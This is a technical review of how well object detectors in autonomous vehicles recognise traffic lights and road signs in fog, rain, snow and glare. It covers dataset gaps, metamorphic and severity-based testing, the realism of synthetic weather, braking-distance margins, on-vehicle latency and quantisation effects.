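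In *Snowy Scenes, Clear Detections*, Garg, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) trained a network on artificial snow and tried it on real bad weather, using 50 images each of snow, rain, fog, smog and smoke from web searches. They report that it did better than the network without snow training, which mistook bus lights for traffic lights in heavy snow and missed lights in fog. They show example pictures but no scores for these images.

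### Results from 2026

Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026), in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, came closest to the ideal experiment. They drove one car with five cameras along four routes in fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight and two levels of darkness, and added good light on the campus route. They then hand-labelled 30 images for each combination. The three detectors were YOLOv8, the much larger Co-DETR, and SAM3, a general-purpose vision model that finds whatever a text prompt names. None had special training for bad weather. On the campus route they scored as follows, averaged over the ten thresholds:

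| Detector | Good light | Direct sunlight | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 0.417 | 0.297 | 0.367 | 0.388 | 0.309 |
| Co-DETR | 0.605 | 0.484 | 0.687 | 0.576 | 0.521 |
| SAM3 | 0.496 | 0.535 | 0.689 | 0.553 | 0.556 |

Direct sunlight lowered the scores of YOLOv8 and Co-DETR by about 0.12 each, more than fog or rain did. This may understate the effect of glare, because the images come equally from five cameras pointing in different directions, and most of them would not have faced the sun.

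Surprisingly, Co-DETR and SAM3 scored higher in fog than in good light. One possible reason is chance. If a class appears only once in 30 images, finding or missing that one object can change the mAP by an eighth or more. Another possible reason is that fog also hides distant objects from the people labelling the images, so the labelled objects are nearer and easier to detect.

Gohari and colleagues next had SAM3 label the rest of their images and trained YOLOv8 on those labels. YOLOv8's average score over the bad conditions rose from 0.342 to 0.502, and the largest gain was 0.327, in direct sunlight on the residential route. The training and test images again came from the same drives, sometimes only half a second apart, so the gain on a new road would probably be smaller. The researchers give no separate scores for traffic lights and stop signs, which are two of the eight classes.

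Lazar and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm report much better results for a complete system that combines camera and lidar and follows each sign from one image to the next. On 221,068 driving sequences from more than 60 countries, it missed 0.52 per cent of signs in clear weather, 0.72 per cent in fog, 0.44 per cent in heavy rain and 0.27 per cent in heavy snow. They attribute the low miss rates in rain and snow to slower driving, which gives the system more images of each sign. Fog is the worst condition because the droplets also scatter the lidar's pulses.

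Much of this success comes from having several chances at each sign. On a harder selection of scenes, the detector found only 73 per cent of signs when each image was counted separately. The miss rate also measures only whether the system found a sign, not whether it read the right speed limit. Without lidar, the detector's score fell from 0.65 to 0.62, but Lazar and colleagues don't break this down by weather, and they have no category for glare.

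As of late 2026, a well-equipped system can find nearly all road signs in rain, snow and most fog. No comparable figures support the same conclusion for traffic lights or for cameras facing a low sun.

### Few images, and often the easier ones

ACDC, one of the main sources of real bad-weather images, has 4,006 images, of which only about 1,000 show fog, according to Panwar and colleagues. Some of the best-known "foggy" and "rainy" datasets, such as Foggy Cityscapes and RainCityscapes, consist of clear images with fog or rain added artificially, according to the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025). Glare and wet-road reflections are labelled even more rarely, according to another survey, *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025).

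Tests on real images of bad weather may also leave out traffic lights and signs. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) trains detectors on images from clear days and tests them on ACDC, but it scores only cars, buses, trucks and people.

Datasets can also exclude the worst moments. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) uses a dataset of Indian road signs at night and in bad weather. The dataset's makers discarded frames with severe glare or motion blur, but a car has to process those frames too, so the study adds a separate test on continuous video, including a drive in rain. The ATLAS labellers marked a distant traffic light only once they could recognise its state, so a light that rain made unrecognisable would not count as a miss. Lazar and colleagues warn that people also struggle to check for faraway signs at night, and they treat their night-time miss rate of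 0.17 per cent as a lower bound.

Another gap is that image labels may not record severity. The label "fog" can cover visibilities of both 100 and 300 metres, although 17 per cent of the direct light from a sign 60 metres away reaches the camera at 100 metres' visibility and 55 per cent at 300. Gray and colleagues describe four types of glare but did not label their images by type. Panwar and colleagues note that testers cannot control how severe real weather is, which makes it hard to repeat a test at the same severity.

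Bad weather reduces detection accuracy most for distant objects, which are hard to detect even in good conditions. A road sign 200 metres away covers only about 10 by 10 pixels in Qualcomm's images. Across all conditions, the company's detector scored 0.51 for signs smaller than 32 by 32 pixels and 0.90 for those larger than 96 by 96. Gohari and colleagues ignored everything smaller than 20 by 20 pixels. That cutoff would exclude most of the lights in ATLAS, which are typically four pixels wide.

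Companies could fill many of these gaps with their own data. Qualcomm's dataset contains 142 million labelled objects, while the public dataset that Lazar and colleagues used for comparison contains 446,000. But Qualcomm's dataset is internal, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Gray and colleagues say that driving companies often have images of signs in glare but keep them private too.

### Why scores from different datasets cannot be ranked

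The best detectors in three of these studies reached almost the same mAP after training on the relevant conditions. The tests have little in common, so the similar scores don't establish that glare, rain and mixed bad weather are about equally hard.

| | Gray and colleagues | Polley and colleagues | Gohari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | American road signs | German traffic lights | Cars, people, traffic lights and others |
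| Conditions | Sun glare | Mostly dry, 8% in rain | Fog, rain, snow, sun, darkness |
| Classes | 41 | 25 | 8 |
| Smallest labelled objects | 6 × 14 pixels | 2 pixels wide | 20 × 20 pixels |
| mAP over ten thresholds | 0.498 | 0.54 | 0.502 |

The number of classes matters because a network that has to tell 41 signs apart can make mistakes that are impossible with eight broad categories. Mean average precision (mAP) also gives every class equal weight, so a few images of one rare sign can affect the score as much as hundreds of images of stop signs.

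The scoring rules differ too. Gohari and colleagues discarded every detection with a confidence below 0.5, which cuts off the part of the precision-recall curve where a detector finds the most objects. Gurbindo and colleagues used only the 0.5 IoU threshold, which gives higher scores than averaging over ten thresholds.

Researchers can't always run one network on every dataset. *Squeeze-Aware-YOLO* (2026) tests a sign detector on Chinese, Bangladeshi and German images and has to train it separately for each. The Bangladeshi dataset divides signs into 15 specific types, while the Chinese and German ones use three or four broad groups. Merging the types into common groups would allow one network to be tested on all three datasets, but it would also change the task, because mistaking one speed limit for another could no longer count as an error.

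## Testing recognition with artificial weather

In tests on real images, the street and the camera often change along with the weather. Artificial weather avoids this problem because software adds fog, rain, snow or flare to a clear image and leaves everything else the same, including the labels. A tester can also choose the severity and repeat the test exactly. However, a network may respond differently to real fog than to an imitation.

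### How a metamorphic test works

Testing a program normally requires knowing the right output for every input, which for thousands of altered images would mean labelling each one by hand. A metamorphic test avoids this by changing an input in a known way and checking that the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. Adding fog to a picture of a red light doesn't move the light or turn it green, so the network should give the same answer as before.

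TigAug, the tool that Lu and colleagues built for testing traffic-light detectors, uses two rules of this kind, called metamorphic relations. Let $m(i)$ be the network's output on an image $i$, and $\tau(i)$ the altered image. If the alteration affects only the weather or the camera, the output should stay the same:

$$m(\tau(i)) = m(i)$$

If the alteration affects the traffic light itself, the output should change in the same way as the image:

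$$m(\tau(i)) = \tau(m(i))$$

For example, if TigAug moves a light 10 pixels to the right, the detected box should also move 10 pixels to the right. If it turns a red light green, the network should report green.

Lu and colleagues compare the network's mAP, averaged over the ten IoU thresholds, on the original and altered test images. Requiring identical detections would be too strict, because a box can shift by a pixel without harm. The labels carry over from the originals, and TigAug adjusts them where it has changed the traffic light.

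TigAug has twelve transformations:

| Family | Transformation | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Rain | Adds raindrops of a set size and density |
| Weather | Snow | Adds a layer of snow at a severity setting of 2 |
| Weather | Fog | Adds a layer of fog at a severity setting of 2 |
| Weather | Lens flare | Adds a flare layer from Adobe Photoshop |
| Camera | Overexposure | Makes the whole image lighter |
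| Camera | Underexposure | Makes the whole image darker |
| Camera | Motion blur | Smears the image with a filter 15 pixels across |
| Traffic light | Colour | Swaps red and green, then flips the light so that red stays on top |
| Traffic light | Position | Moves some lights sideways by the width of their box |
| Traffic light | Addition | Copies some lights to new places |
| Traffic light | Rotation | Turns upright lights horizontal and horizontal ones upright |
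| Traffic light | Scale | Shrinks the scene, as if the camera were farther away |

### What TigAug found

Lu and colleagues trained four detectors on unaltered images from two datasets: YOLOv5, YOLOX, Faster R-CNN and SSD, which is a single-pass design like the YOLO models. The LISA traffic-light dataset (separate from the sign dataset of the same name) provided 36,265 images from California with 109,475 labelled lights. Bosch provided 10,300 images with 24,242 lights. The table compares each detector's mAP on the original test images with its average over all twelve altered versions.

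| Detector | LISA, original | LISA, altered | Loss | Bosch, original | Bosch, altered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.615 | 0.422 | 31.4% | 0.283 | 0.163 | 42.4% |
| YOLOX | 0.624 | 0.426 | 31.7% | 0.220 | 0.156 | 29.1% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.459 | 0.212 | 53.9% | 0.155 | 0.081 | 48.0% |
| SSD | 0.315 | 0.168 | 46.7% | 0.057 | 0.037 | 35.4% |

The eight relative losses average 39.8 per cent. This average gives SSD on Bosch, which hardly worked in the first place, the same weight as YOLOX on LISA.

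Fog caused the largest loss of the four weather effects, 50.3 per cent on average, but the results varied widely. Faster R-CNN's score on LISA fell from 0.459 to 0.071, while YOLOX's score on Bosch fell only from 0.220 to 0.207. Motion blur reduced scores by 63.5 per cent, perhaps because a 15-pixel smear is several times as wide as a distant traffic light. Rotation caused a slightly larger loss, 63.9 per cent, and scaling caused the smallest, 17.1 per cent.

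In the weather and camera tests, the detectors missed traffic lights, reported the wrong state, or mistook a car's rear light for a traffic light. A map could help a car reject many of the false lights, but it could not correct a wrong colour. Lu and colleagues show examples of each error but do not count them, so it is unclear how often a detector reported red as green.

When TigAug changed the lights themselves, the detectors sometimes missed the changed light or drew its box in the wrong place. In other images, they found the changed light but missed or misread an unchanged one nearby.

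### Retraining, and images that looked wrong

Lu and colleagues next retrained the detectors separately for each effect, adding a fifth of the altered training images to the original ones. The retrained detectors scored 67.5 per cent higher on average than the original ones on altered test images, and about the same as before on unaltered ones. YOLOv5 retrained on all twelve effects together scored 0.608 on the altered LISA images, almost as high as the original model's 0.615 on the unaltered ones. The process is fairly quick. TigAug takes 0.88 seconds to make an image, and retraining takes about 14 hours for one effect or 36 hours for all twelve.

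Three graduate students spent two person-months checking whether the altered LISA images looked natural. They judged 27.9 per cent unnatural on average. The share was below 10 per cent for rain, over- and underexposure, motion blur and scaling, but between 32 and 56 per cent for the other seven transformations, including fog, snow and flare.

Many of the unnatural flare images showed flare at night. In a large share of the unnatural fog and snow images, even people could not see the traffic light. A flawless detector would have missed those lights too, so some of the 50.3 per cent loss in fog was unavoidable. Lu and colleagues confirmed that the original detectors lost less once the unnatural images were removed. They also found that training on such images did not lower the detectors' scores on natural ones.

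### The first failure coefficient

TigAug applies each weather effect at one setting, so it doesn't measure how much fog a network can tolerate. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, measure this by raising the severity until the network's output changes. Let $\varphi(x,s)$ be a clear image $x$ with artificial weather of severity $s$, where 0 leaves the image unchanged and 1 is the software's maximum. The first failure coefficient of a model $M$ on that image is the lowest severity at which its output no longer matches its output in clear weather:

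$$FFC(x) = \min\{\,s : M(\varphi(x,s)) \not\approx M(x)\,\}$$

Two outputs match if they name the same class of object and their boxes overlap by more than a chosen amount. The model's score for a type of weather is the average coefficient over all $N$ test images:

$$AFFC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} FFC(x)$$

The search starts at zero and raises the severity in steps of 0.025. Suppose a network finds a car in a clear image, and the tester requires an overlap of at least 0.5. The results for fog might look like this:

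| Severity | Class | Overlap with the clear-weather box | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Car | 1.00 | Yes |
| 0.025 | Car | 0.99 | Yes |
| ... | Car | Slowly falling | Yes |
| 0.600 | Car | 0.74 | Yes |
| 0.625 | Truck | 0.72 | No |

The search stops after 26 images, and the coefficient is 0.625. The box was still good enough, but the class had changed.

A binary search, which repeatedly halves the range, would need only about six images. But it works only if a network that has failed at one severity also fails at every higher one, and Pettersen and Zhu don't know whether this is true. Suppose a network fails at 0.30, recovers at 0.325 and fails for good at 0.70. A binary search starting at 0.5 would get a correct output there, test only higher severities and report 0.70, missing the failure at 0.30 that the slower search finds.

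### Results for four detectors

Pettersen and Zhu tested four pretrained models: YOLOv5s, YOLOv11s, Faster R-CNN and a model from the Detectron2 toolkit. They used 100 images, 60 from dashcams and 40 from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They added fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, extra brightness and darkness with a software library called Automold. The table gives the average first failure coefficient in per cent, with the standard deviation (a measure of how much the results varied between images) in brackets.

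| Model | Fog | Rain | Sun flare | All seven conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 70.0 (18.4) | 62.1 (20.4) | 84.4 (13.6) | 71.9 |
| YOLOv11s | 61.1 (27.5) | 40.2 (23.9) | 52.7 (25.5) | 43.5 |
| YOLOv5s | 59.0 (26.1) | 39.4 (25.9) | 50.4 (29.3) | 43.0 |
| Detectron2 | 54.2 (25.1) | 40.4 (20.9) | 54.5 (36.7) | 39.6 |

Faster R-CNN tolerated the most weather in every column. Part of its overall lead comes from the brightness test. Its output did not change even at full severity, while the YOLO models failed at about 25 per cent severity. Without that test, the overall scores would be roughly 67 for Faster R-CNN and 46 for each YOLO model.

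These scores measure consistency, not accuracy. The method compares a model's output in artificial weather with its output in clear weather, so a model can pass even if it mistakes a van for a truck in both. The method also considers only the object that the model recognises best in each image. In a street scene, that is more likely to be a large nearby car than a distant traffic light, which would probably disappear much sooner.

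TigAug produced the opposite ranking, with Faster R-CNN losing a larger share of its score than either YOLO model. The two experiments used different software, training data and objects, any of which could explain the disagreement. Results on real photographs support Pettersen and Zhu's order, at least for road users. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Faster R-CNN kept 80 per cent of its clear-weather score on average across fog, rain, snow and night, while three YOLO models kept 73 to 75 per cent. The best YOLO model still scored higher in those conditions, 0.51 against 0.45, because its clear-weather score was higher.

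### What retraining improved and what it made worse

Pettersen and Zhu also tested whether training on artificial weather raises the coefficient. They used four versions of a YOLOv5s model that a student racing team at Oxford Brookes University had trained to find coloured cones beside a track. The first was trained without artificial weather. The second was trained on all seven effects and on additional images of orange cones. The third version's training data also included orange cones in artificial weather, and the fourth's added real images of bad weather and lighting.

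On 100 images of race tracks, the average coefficient over the seven conditions rose from 83.9 per cent in the first version to 89.6 per cent in the second. For sun flare it rose from 65 to 92.5, and for brightness from 86.7 to 100. It rose by only 2 to 5 points for rain and darkness, and showed no clear pattern for fog. The third and fourth versions did slightly worse overall than the second, although they had trained on more.

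In snow, all the retrained versions did worse than the original, which scored 72.4 per cent; the best of them scored 69.7. Pettersen and Zhu suggest that this may be "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses an old ability while learning a new one. That explanation is uncertain, because the new training included artificial snow. The difference could also be partly chance. If the coefficients varied from image to image by about 20 points, as they did in the first experiment, an average over 100 images would have a margin of error of about 4 points. Testing both versions on the same images should reduce that margin.

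The original cone detector scored nearly twice as high as the YOLOv5s model in the street test, even though both were built on the same network and tested with the same software effects. Bright cones beside a track are probably easier to recognise than the mixed objects in street scenes. A coefficient therefore applies only to the task and images used to measure it, and a good one for cones doesn't show how well a detector will recognise traffic lights.

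### Does artificial weather affect networks as real weather does?

If a traffic-light detector passes tests like these, concluding that it is safe in real weather still requires several assumptions, starting with the assumption that the artificial effects are realistic.

How real a synthetic image looks to people is a poor guide to how well it trains a detector. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, 22 people compared pairs of foggy images, one from a new program and one from an older one, and judged the new program's image more realistic 93 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained separate detectors on each program's fog, and finished training them on real fog. To make the comparison fairer, they gave the older program better distance estimates. On real foggy images, the best detector scored 0.272 with the new program and 0.279 with the older one,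 which was not a significant difference.

A more direct approach is to test whether models that do well in artificial weather also do well in real weather. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, did this for segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image as road, car, sky and so on. All the models had trained on the same clear street scenes. The researchers measured the correlation between the models' scores on 15 artificial effects and their scores on ACDC's real images of fog, rain, snow and night. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

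| Artificial effect | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial effects as a group can reliably stand in for real conditions when comparing models, but the result for fog is much weaker. A correlation of 0.349 means that scores on artificial fog account for only about 12 per cent of the variation in scores on real fog, and scores on artificial frost were a better predictor. Even a perfect correlation would only help a developer choose between models, and would not show how many lights the chosen model misses on a foggy road.

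*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) had already suggested a connection between detectors' performance in artificial and natural weather, but it noted that many of the real images labelled "rainy" showed only wet roads. A detector can do well on such images even if it cannot cope with heavy rain.

Artificial fog probably doesn't reproduce the effect of real fog on traffic lights well. TigAug adds its fog as a layer over the whole image, apparently without using the distance to each object, whereas real fog hides distant lights far more than near ones. The standard scattering model does use distance, but Xie, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *SynFog* that it handles street lamps and headlights badly and ignores light that the surroundings reflect into the fog. The model also leaves out the camera's effect on the image. In real foggy photographs, noise becomes more visible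 as the fog thickens and software stretches the remaining contrast. Fog added to a finished clear photograph brings no such noise, so a network might detect faint lamps that would be lost in a real foggy photograph.

Artificial rain has a similar problem. TigAug simulates rain by adding falling drops, so a detector could pass its rain test without being tested on drops on the windscreen or reflections on the road.

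### A severity scale without metres

Pettersen and Zhu conclude that relying on Faster R-CNN is dangerous when fog exceeds 70 per cent severity. A carmaker couldn't use this limit to define an operational design domain, because nobody knows what visibility it corresponds to; it might be 200 metres or 40 metres. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge the problem and call for a conversion from fog severity to visibility and from rain severity to millimetres per hour.

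For some effects, the severity scale may not be smooth. As the artificial rain increased, the confidence of all four models dropped suddenly at about 40 and 60 per cent severity. In snow it collapsed between 0 and 2.5 per cent, then gradually recovered. Because all the models changed at the same points, Pettersen and Zhu attribute the changes to the software that generates the weather. The average failure points for rain, about 40 per cent for three models and 62 per cent for Faster R-CNN, are close to the two sudden drops, so they may also reflect the software.

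An arbitrary scale also makes it impossible to judge which weather is worst. Artificial fog at TigAug's setting halved the average score for traffic lights. Real fog in ACDC lowered the scores of the five detectors in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* by at most 3 per cent, while real rain lowered them by 19 to 35 per cent. Those detectors weren't used to detect traffic lights, for which results were far worse in Gurbindo and colleagues' test on the same dataset's fog. Without a visibility figure for either fog, there is no way to tell whether TigAug's was thicker than ACDC's or traffic lights are harder to see.

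Panwar and colleagues set the density of their artificial fog on a physical scale, visibility in metres. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) does the same, at 75, 50 and 30 metres, and notes that real datasets usually don't record visibility. A test on artificial fog can therefore give a limit in metres, but hardly any real images have the recorded visibility needed to check it.

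*Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes a fog chamber in Clermont-Ferrand, France, that is 30 metres long and measures visibility continuously. The chamber can produce fog with small or large droplets, and the researchers tested cameras in it at visibilities between 10 and 60 metres.

Thicker fog can partly make up for having only 30 metres in which to test recognition of distant traffic lights. At a visibility of 20 metres, about 1 per cent of the direct light from a lamp 30 metres away reaches the camera. The same share arrives from a lamp 150 metres away when visibility is 100 metres. The nearer lamp would look five times as wide, so the tester would need a smaller one.

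This would let a tester check the software directly. The tester could photograph a traffic light in the chamber in clear air and again in measured fog, add artificial fog of the same visibility to the clear photograph, and compare the network's outputs on the two foggy images. Xie and colleagues did something similar with a colour chart in a glass box 1.5 metres long. They measured the density of real fog with a laser and simulated the same box at that density, but they compared the colours in the images, not the outputs of a traffic-light detector.

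### When nobody could see the light

TigAug's first relation requires the network's output to stay the same however thick the fog is, which makes sense for light fog. When fog hides the lamp completely, a good network should stop reporting a colour, but the relation counts this as an error. Worse, a network that still reports "green" passes if the light was green in the clear image, even though the foggy image no longer shows the colour. A car that treats an undetected light as red would be safer with the network that fails the test.

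Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose requiring a network's output to stay the same only under changes that don't affect people's judgement. To find how large those changes can be, they showed about 2,000 people altered photographs for 0.2 seconds each and asked whether there was a car in the picture. They scored the visible change in each photograph from 0 to 1, sorted the photographs by that score, and looked for the point at which people began to do significantly worse.

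People's accuracy held up to a change of 0.84 with artificial frost, but only to 0.48 with random shifts of colour. Hu and colleagues then tested 13 image-recognition networks within these ranges and found weaknesses that existing tests had missed. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to 14 effects over the full range of severity. It found a larger gap between networks and people than earlier tests had indicated, which is a good argument against testing at only a few fixed severities.

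The same method would suit traffic lights, but the limits would have to come from new experiments, because recognising a car in a photograph is a different task from reading a lamp a few pixels wide. For glare, the fairer comparison is with a person looking at the real scene. If the sun has saturated the camera's image, people looking at that image can't read the light either, so the test wouldn't count the network's failure as an error. A driver at the junction might still see the light clearly.

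### An average hides the early failures

A model whose first failure coefficient averages 70 per cent still fails on some images at much lower severity. If the coefficients for Faster R-CNN in fog followed a bell curve with the published average and standard deviation, half the images would fail before 70 per cent severity, one in six before 52 per cent, and one in forty before 34 per cent. For YOLOv11s, whose results varied more, one in six would fail before 34 per cent. These figures are approximate, because no coefficient can exceed 100 per cent and the real distribution therefore can't be an exact bell curve.

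Pettersen and Zhu recognise this and suggest using the standard deviation along with the average. A safer limit would be the severity at which only a very small share of images, such as one in a thousand, has failed. Their 100 images are too few for that, because a model that passed all 100 at some severity could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 independent images with no failures.

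A car that stores earlier detections can compensate for a recognition failure on one image, but not for a long run of failures. Tests that apply artificial weather to separate photographs can't show whether to expect isolated failures or long runs.

### Training on the same software

The 67.5 per cent gain in TigAug has the same weakness as Gakhar and colleagues' result, because the same software altered both the training and the test images. Only a test on real fog can show whether the detectors learned to handle more than the software's artificial effect.

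In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, researchers trained Faster R-CNN on 270,000 images from Waymo, either clear or with artificial fog. They tested it on artificial fog and on 1,140 images of real fog from another dataset. They measured how well it detected vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists using mean average precision (mAP).

| Training images | Artificial fog, 150 m visibility | Real fog |
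|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.264 | 0.065 |
| Artificial fog, 150 m | 0.319 | 0.063 |
| Artificial fog, 50 to 300 m | 0.319 | 0.059 |

Training on artificial fog raised the score on artificial fog by about a fifth but slightly lowered the score on real fog. Varying the density of the training fog gave about the same result on artificial fog with a quarter fewer images, but it gave the lowest score of all on real fog.

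All three scores on real fog are so low that fog was probably not the only obstacle. The real images came from different cameras and roads, which may have hidden a benefit from the fog training. Still, the result fits Gurbindo and colleagues' finding that training on artificial weather barely helped with traffic lights in real fog.

Artificial fog may be more useful as preparation for training on real fog. A detector trained on about 800 of the real foggy images scored 0.255 on other images from the same dataset. Training on artificial fog first lowered the score to between 0.236 and 0.249 at the normal learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch of images changes the network. At ten times that rate, the scores were between 0.257 and 0.267. The best result was only 0.012 above training on real fog alone, and the researchers appear to have chosen the learning rate by its results on the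 test images, which tends to exaggerate a gain.

Simulation might help more if it were more realistic. Xie and colleagues traced the paths of light through simulated fog and modelled the lens, the sensor and its noise. They report that detection in real fog was more accurate with fog-removal networks trained on these images than with networks trained on other artificial fog.

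## Real-time models on the vehicle and in simulated driving

Researchers who test a detector on stored photographs can use a powerful computer and wait for each result. A car has a much less powerful computer and keeps moving while that computer processes each image, so a correct detection at a junction helps only if it arrives while the car can still stop.

### How far away the car must recognise a red light

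During the delay $t$ between the camera's exposure and the start of braking, a car at speed $v$ travels $vt$. If it then brakes at a constant rate $b$, it needs another $v^2/(2b)$ to stop. It must therefore recognise a red light at a distance of at least

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

If we assume a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 3 m/s², a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres during the delay and 32 while braking, or 39 metres in all. At 80 km/h it travels 11 and 82 metres, or 93 in all. The assumed braking is three times as hard as the gentle stop in the Karlsruhe example. The assumed delay is slightly longer than the worst one recorded there, which leaves some time for the brakes to respond.

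Fog shortens the distance from which the network can read the light. Suppose, for illustration, that a network can read a lamp as long as 10 per cent of its direct light reaches the camera. At visibility $V$, the share that reaches a camera at distance $d$ is $0.05^{d/V}$, so this network can read the lamp from up to about $0.77V$ away. The table subtracts the 39 or 93 metres from that distance. For clear air, it instead uses the average distance at which the Karlsruhe car first read far-off lights correctly.

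| Conditions | Network reads the light from | Margin at 50 km/h | Margin at 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 170 m | 130 m | 76 m |
| Visibility 200 m | 154 m | 115 m | 60 m |
| Visibility 100 m | 77 m | 38 m | −17 m |
| Visibility 50 m | 38 m | −1 m | −55 m |

A slower network reduces the margin more gradually. Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance at 50 km/h and 2.2 metres at 80 km/h, so at 50 km/h in 100-metre visibility the delay could grow by 2.7 seconds before the car overran the line. A slippery road has a larger effect, because a car that can brake at only 1.5 m/s² needs 71 metres to stop from 50 km/h, which cuts the margin in the same fog from 38 metres to 6.

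The car can regain the margin by slowing down. Solving the formula for speed gives

$$v = -bt + \sqrt{b^2t^2 + 2bd}$$

With the original delay and braking, a vehicle using this network could drive at up to 72 km/h when visibility is 100 metres, and at just under 50 km/h when it is 50 metres.

### Delay, frame rate and heat

*Beyond Benchmarks* tests a sign-recognition system on a small computer in a moving car. The computer, a Jetson Orin Nano, costs 399 dollars and performs up to 67 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The Mobileye EyeQ6 Lite, a typical chip for sign recognition in production cars, performs 5 trillion. One network finds the signs, a tracker follows them from image to image, and another network identifies each one in about 20 milliseconds.

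The camera delivers 30 images a second, but the system could process 13 a second when it ran the networks on every image. Running them on every third image, and carrying the results over to the images in between, raised the rate to 32. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, also rose slightly, from 78.3 to 80.5 per cent. When the networks ran on only every thirtieth image, the score fell to 28.5 per cent, partly because signs moved too far between detections for the tracker to follow.

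Those figures come from recorded video. During a 55-minute drive, finding and tracking the signs took 66 milliseconds instead of 37, identifying each one took 35 instead of 22, and the rate halved to 16 images a second. The researchers suspect that camera capture, data logging and changes in processor speed slowed the system, but they did not separate the causes. For an image with two signs, the delay would grow from about 80 to 136 milliseconds, and a car at 50 km/h would travel less than a metre in the added time.

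Waiting for several readings to agree adds further delay. The system made about five detections a second, so at the car's top speed of 71 km/h it moved roughly 4 metres between them. The system fixed a sign's label only after the label had appeared in at least three of the last five readings, by which time the car had travelled at least another 8 metres.

Heat did not slow the computer down. Its graphics processor stayed below 61°C on the bench and averaged 48°C in the car, where the air conditioning probably cooled it. A sealed housing behind a windscreen in summer could get much hotter.

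A high frame rate can also be misleading. The system ran fastest on unlit country roads, at 42 images a second, but its mAP at the 0.5 threshold was only 0.57 there. In dense city traffic at night, it processed 32 images a second and scored 0.73. In rain it scored 0.61. The system was faster on the country roads partly because they had fewer signs and partly because it spent no further time on signs it failed to detect.

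Three existing sign-recognition systems scored 0.90 to 0.94 on selected images but only 0.61 to 0.70 on continuous video from the same drives, with the moments of glare and blur left in.

A network with a low average delay can still be slow on occasional images. *FALCON* (2026) compares processing times for networks that estimate which parts of the space around a car are occupied. Networks that do a fixed amount of computation took almost the same time on every image, while one whose computation depends on the scene sometimes missed its deadline. The stopping calculation should therefore use the longest likely delay.

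### Do compressed networks lose more in bad weather?

Researchers usually train networks with 32-bit numbers. To fit a network onto a small chip, engineers often convert it to 8-bit integers, which need a quarter of the memory. This conversion, called quantisation, divides each number $x$ by a step size $s$ and rounds the result:

$$q = \mathrm{round}(x/s)$$

If the numbers lie between −1 and 1, the step is 1/127, or about 0.0079. A value of 0.4237 becomes 54, which represents 0.4252. Rounding errors like this might do more harm in fog, where there is already little contrast between a sign's digits and its background.

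In *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025) tested five sizes of the YOLO12 detector on everyday photographs with added noise, blur and other defects. The table shows three of them. Scores are mAP over the ten IoU thresholds, and losses are relative to each version's own score on clean images.

| Size | Clean, 32-bit | Clean, 8-bit | Loss in noise, 32-bit | Loss in noise, 8-bit | Loss in blur, 32-bit | Loss in blur, 8-bit |
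|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 0.405 | 0.333 | 59.3% | 60.6% | 13.1% | 13.2% |
| Medium | 0.523 | 0.485 | 31.6% | 36.1% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Extra large | 0.551 | 0.520 | 27.2% | 34.7% | 11.9% | 15.1% |

The 8-bit versions lost more performance to noise at every size, but showed no consistent pattern with blur. Lower contrast, the defect most like fog, usually reduced performance by less than 2 per cent at any precision. However, the test removed only 30 to 60 per cent of the contrast, while fog with 100-metre visibility removes 70 per cent of a sign's contrast at 40 metres. The test did not include fog, rain or glare.

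Compression can still be worthwhile in bad conditions if it lets a larger network meet the same deadline. The medium network took 6.9 milliseconds per image at 8 bits, while the small one took 8.6 at 32 bits. In the stronger noise, the medium network would score about 0.31 and the small one 0.25. The best choice on that graphics card was 16 bits, which lost almost no accuracy and ran slightly faster than 8 bits at every size, but some chips for cars have less flexible hardware.

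Engineers choose the step sizes by running sample images through the network, so Karimov and colleagues also tried including some degraded images. This cut the largest network's loss in strong noise from 34.7 to 28.1 per cent but made little difference to most of the others.

The most direct test with weather effects comes from a different task, counting people in crowds. In *CrowdCC*, Hasan and Peng (2026) ran 26 crowd-counting networks on images with 23 artificial defects, including haze, rain, snow and lens flare. Converting the networks to 8 bits made some more robust and others less. Four also ran more slowly at 8 bits than at 16, because the chip spent time converting data between formats or could not run every operation at 8 bits.

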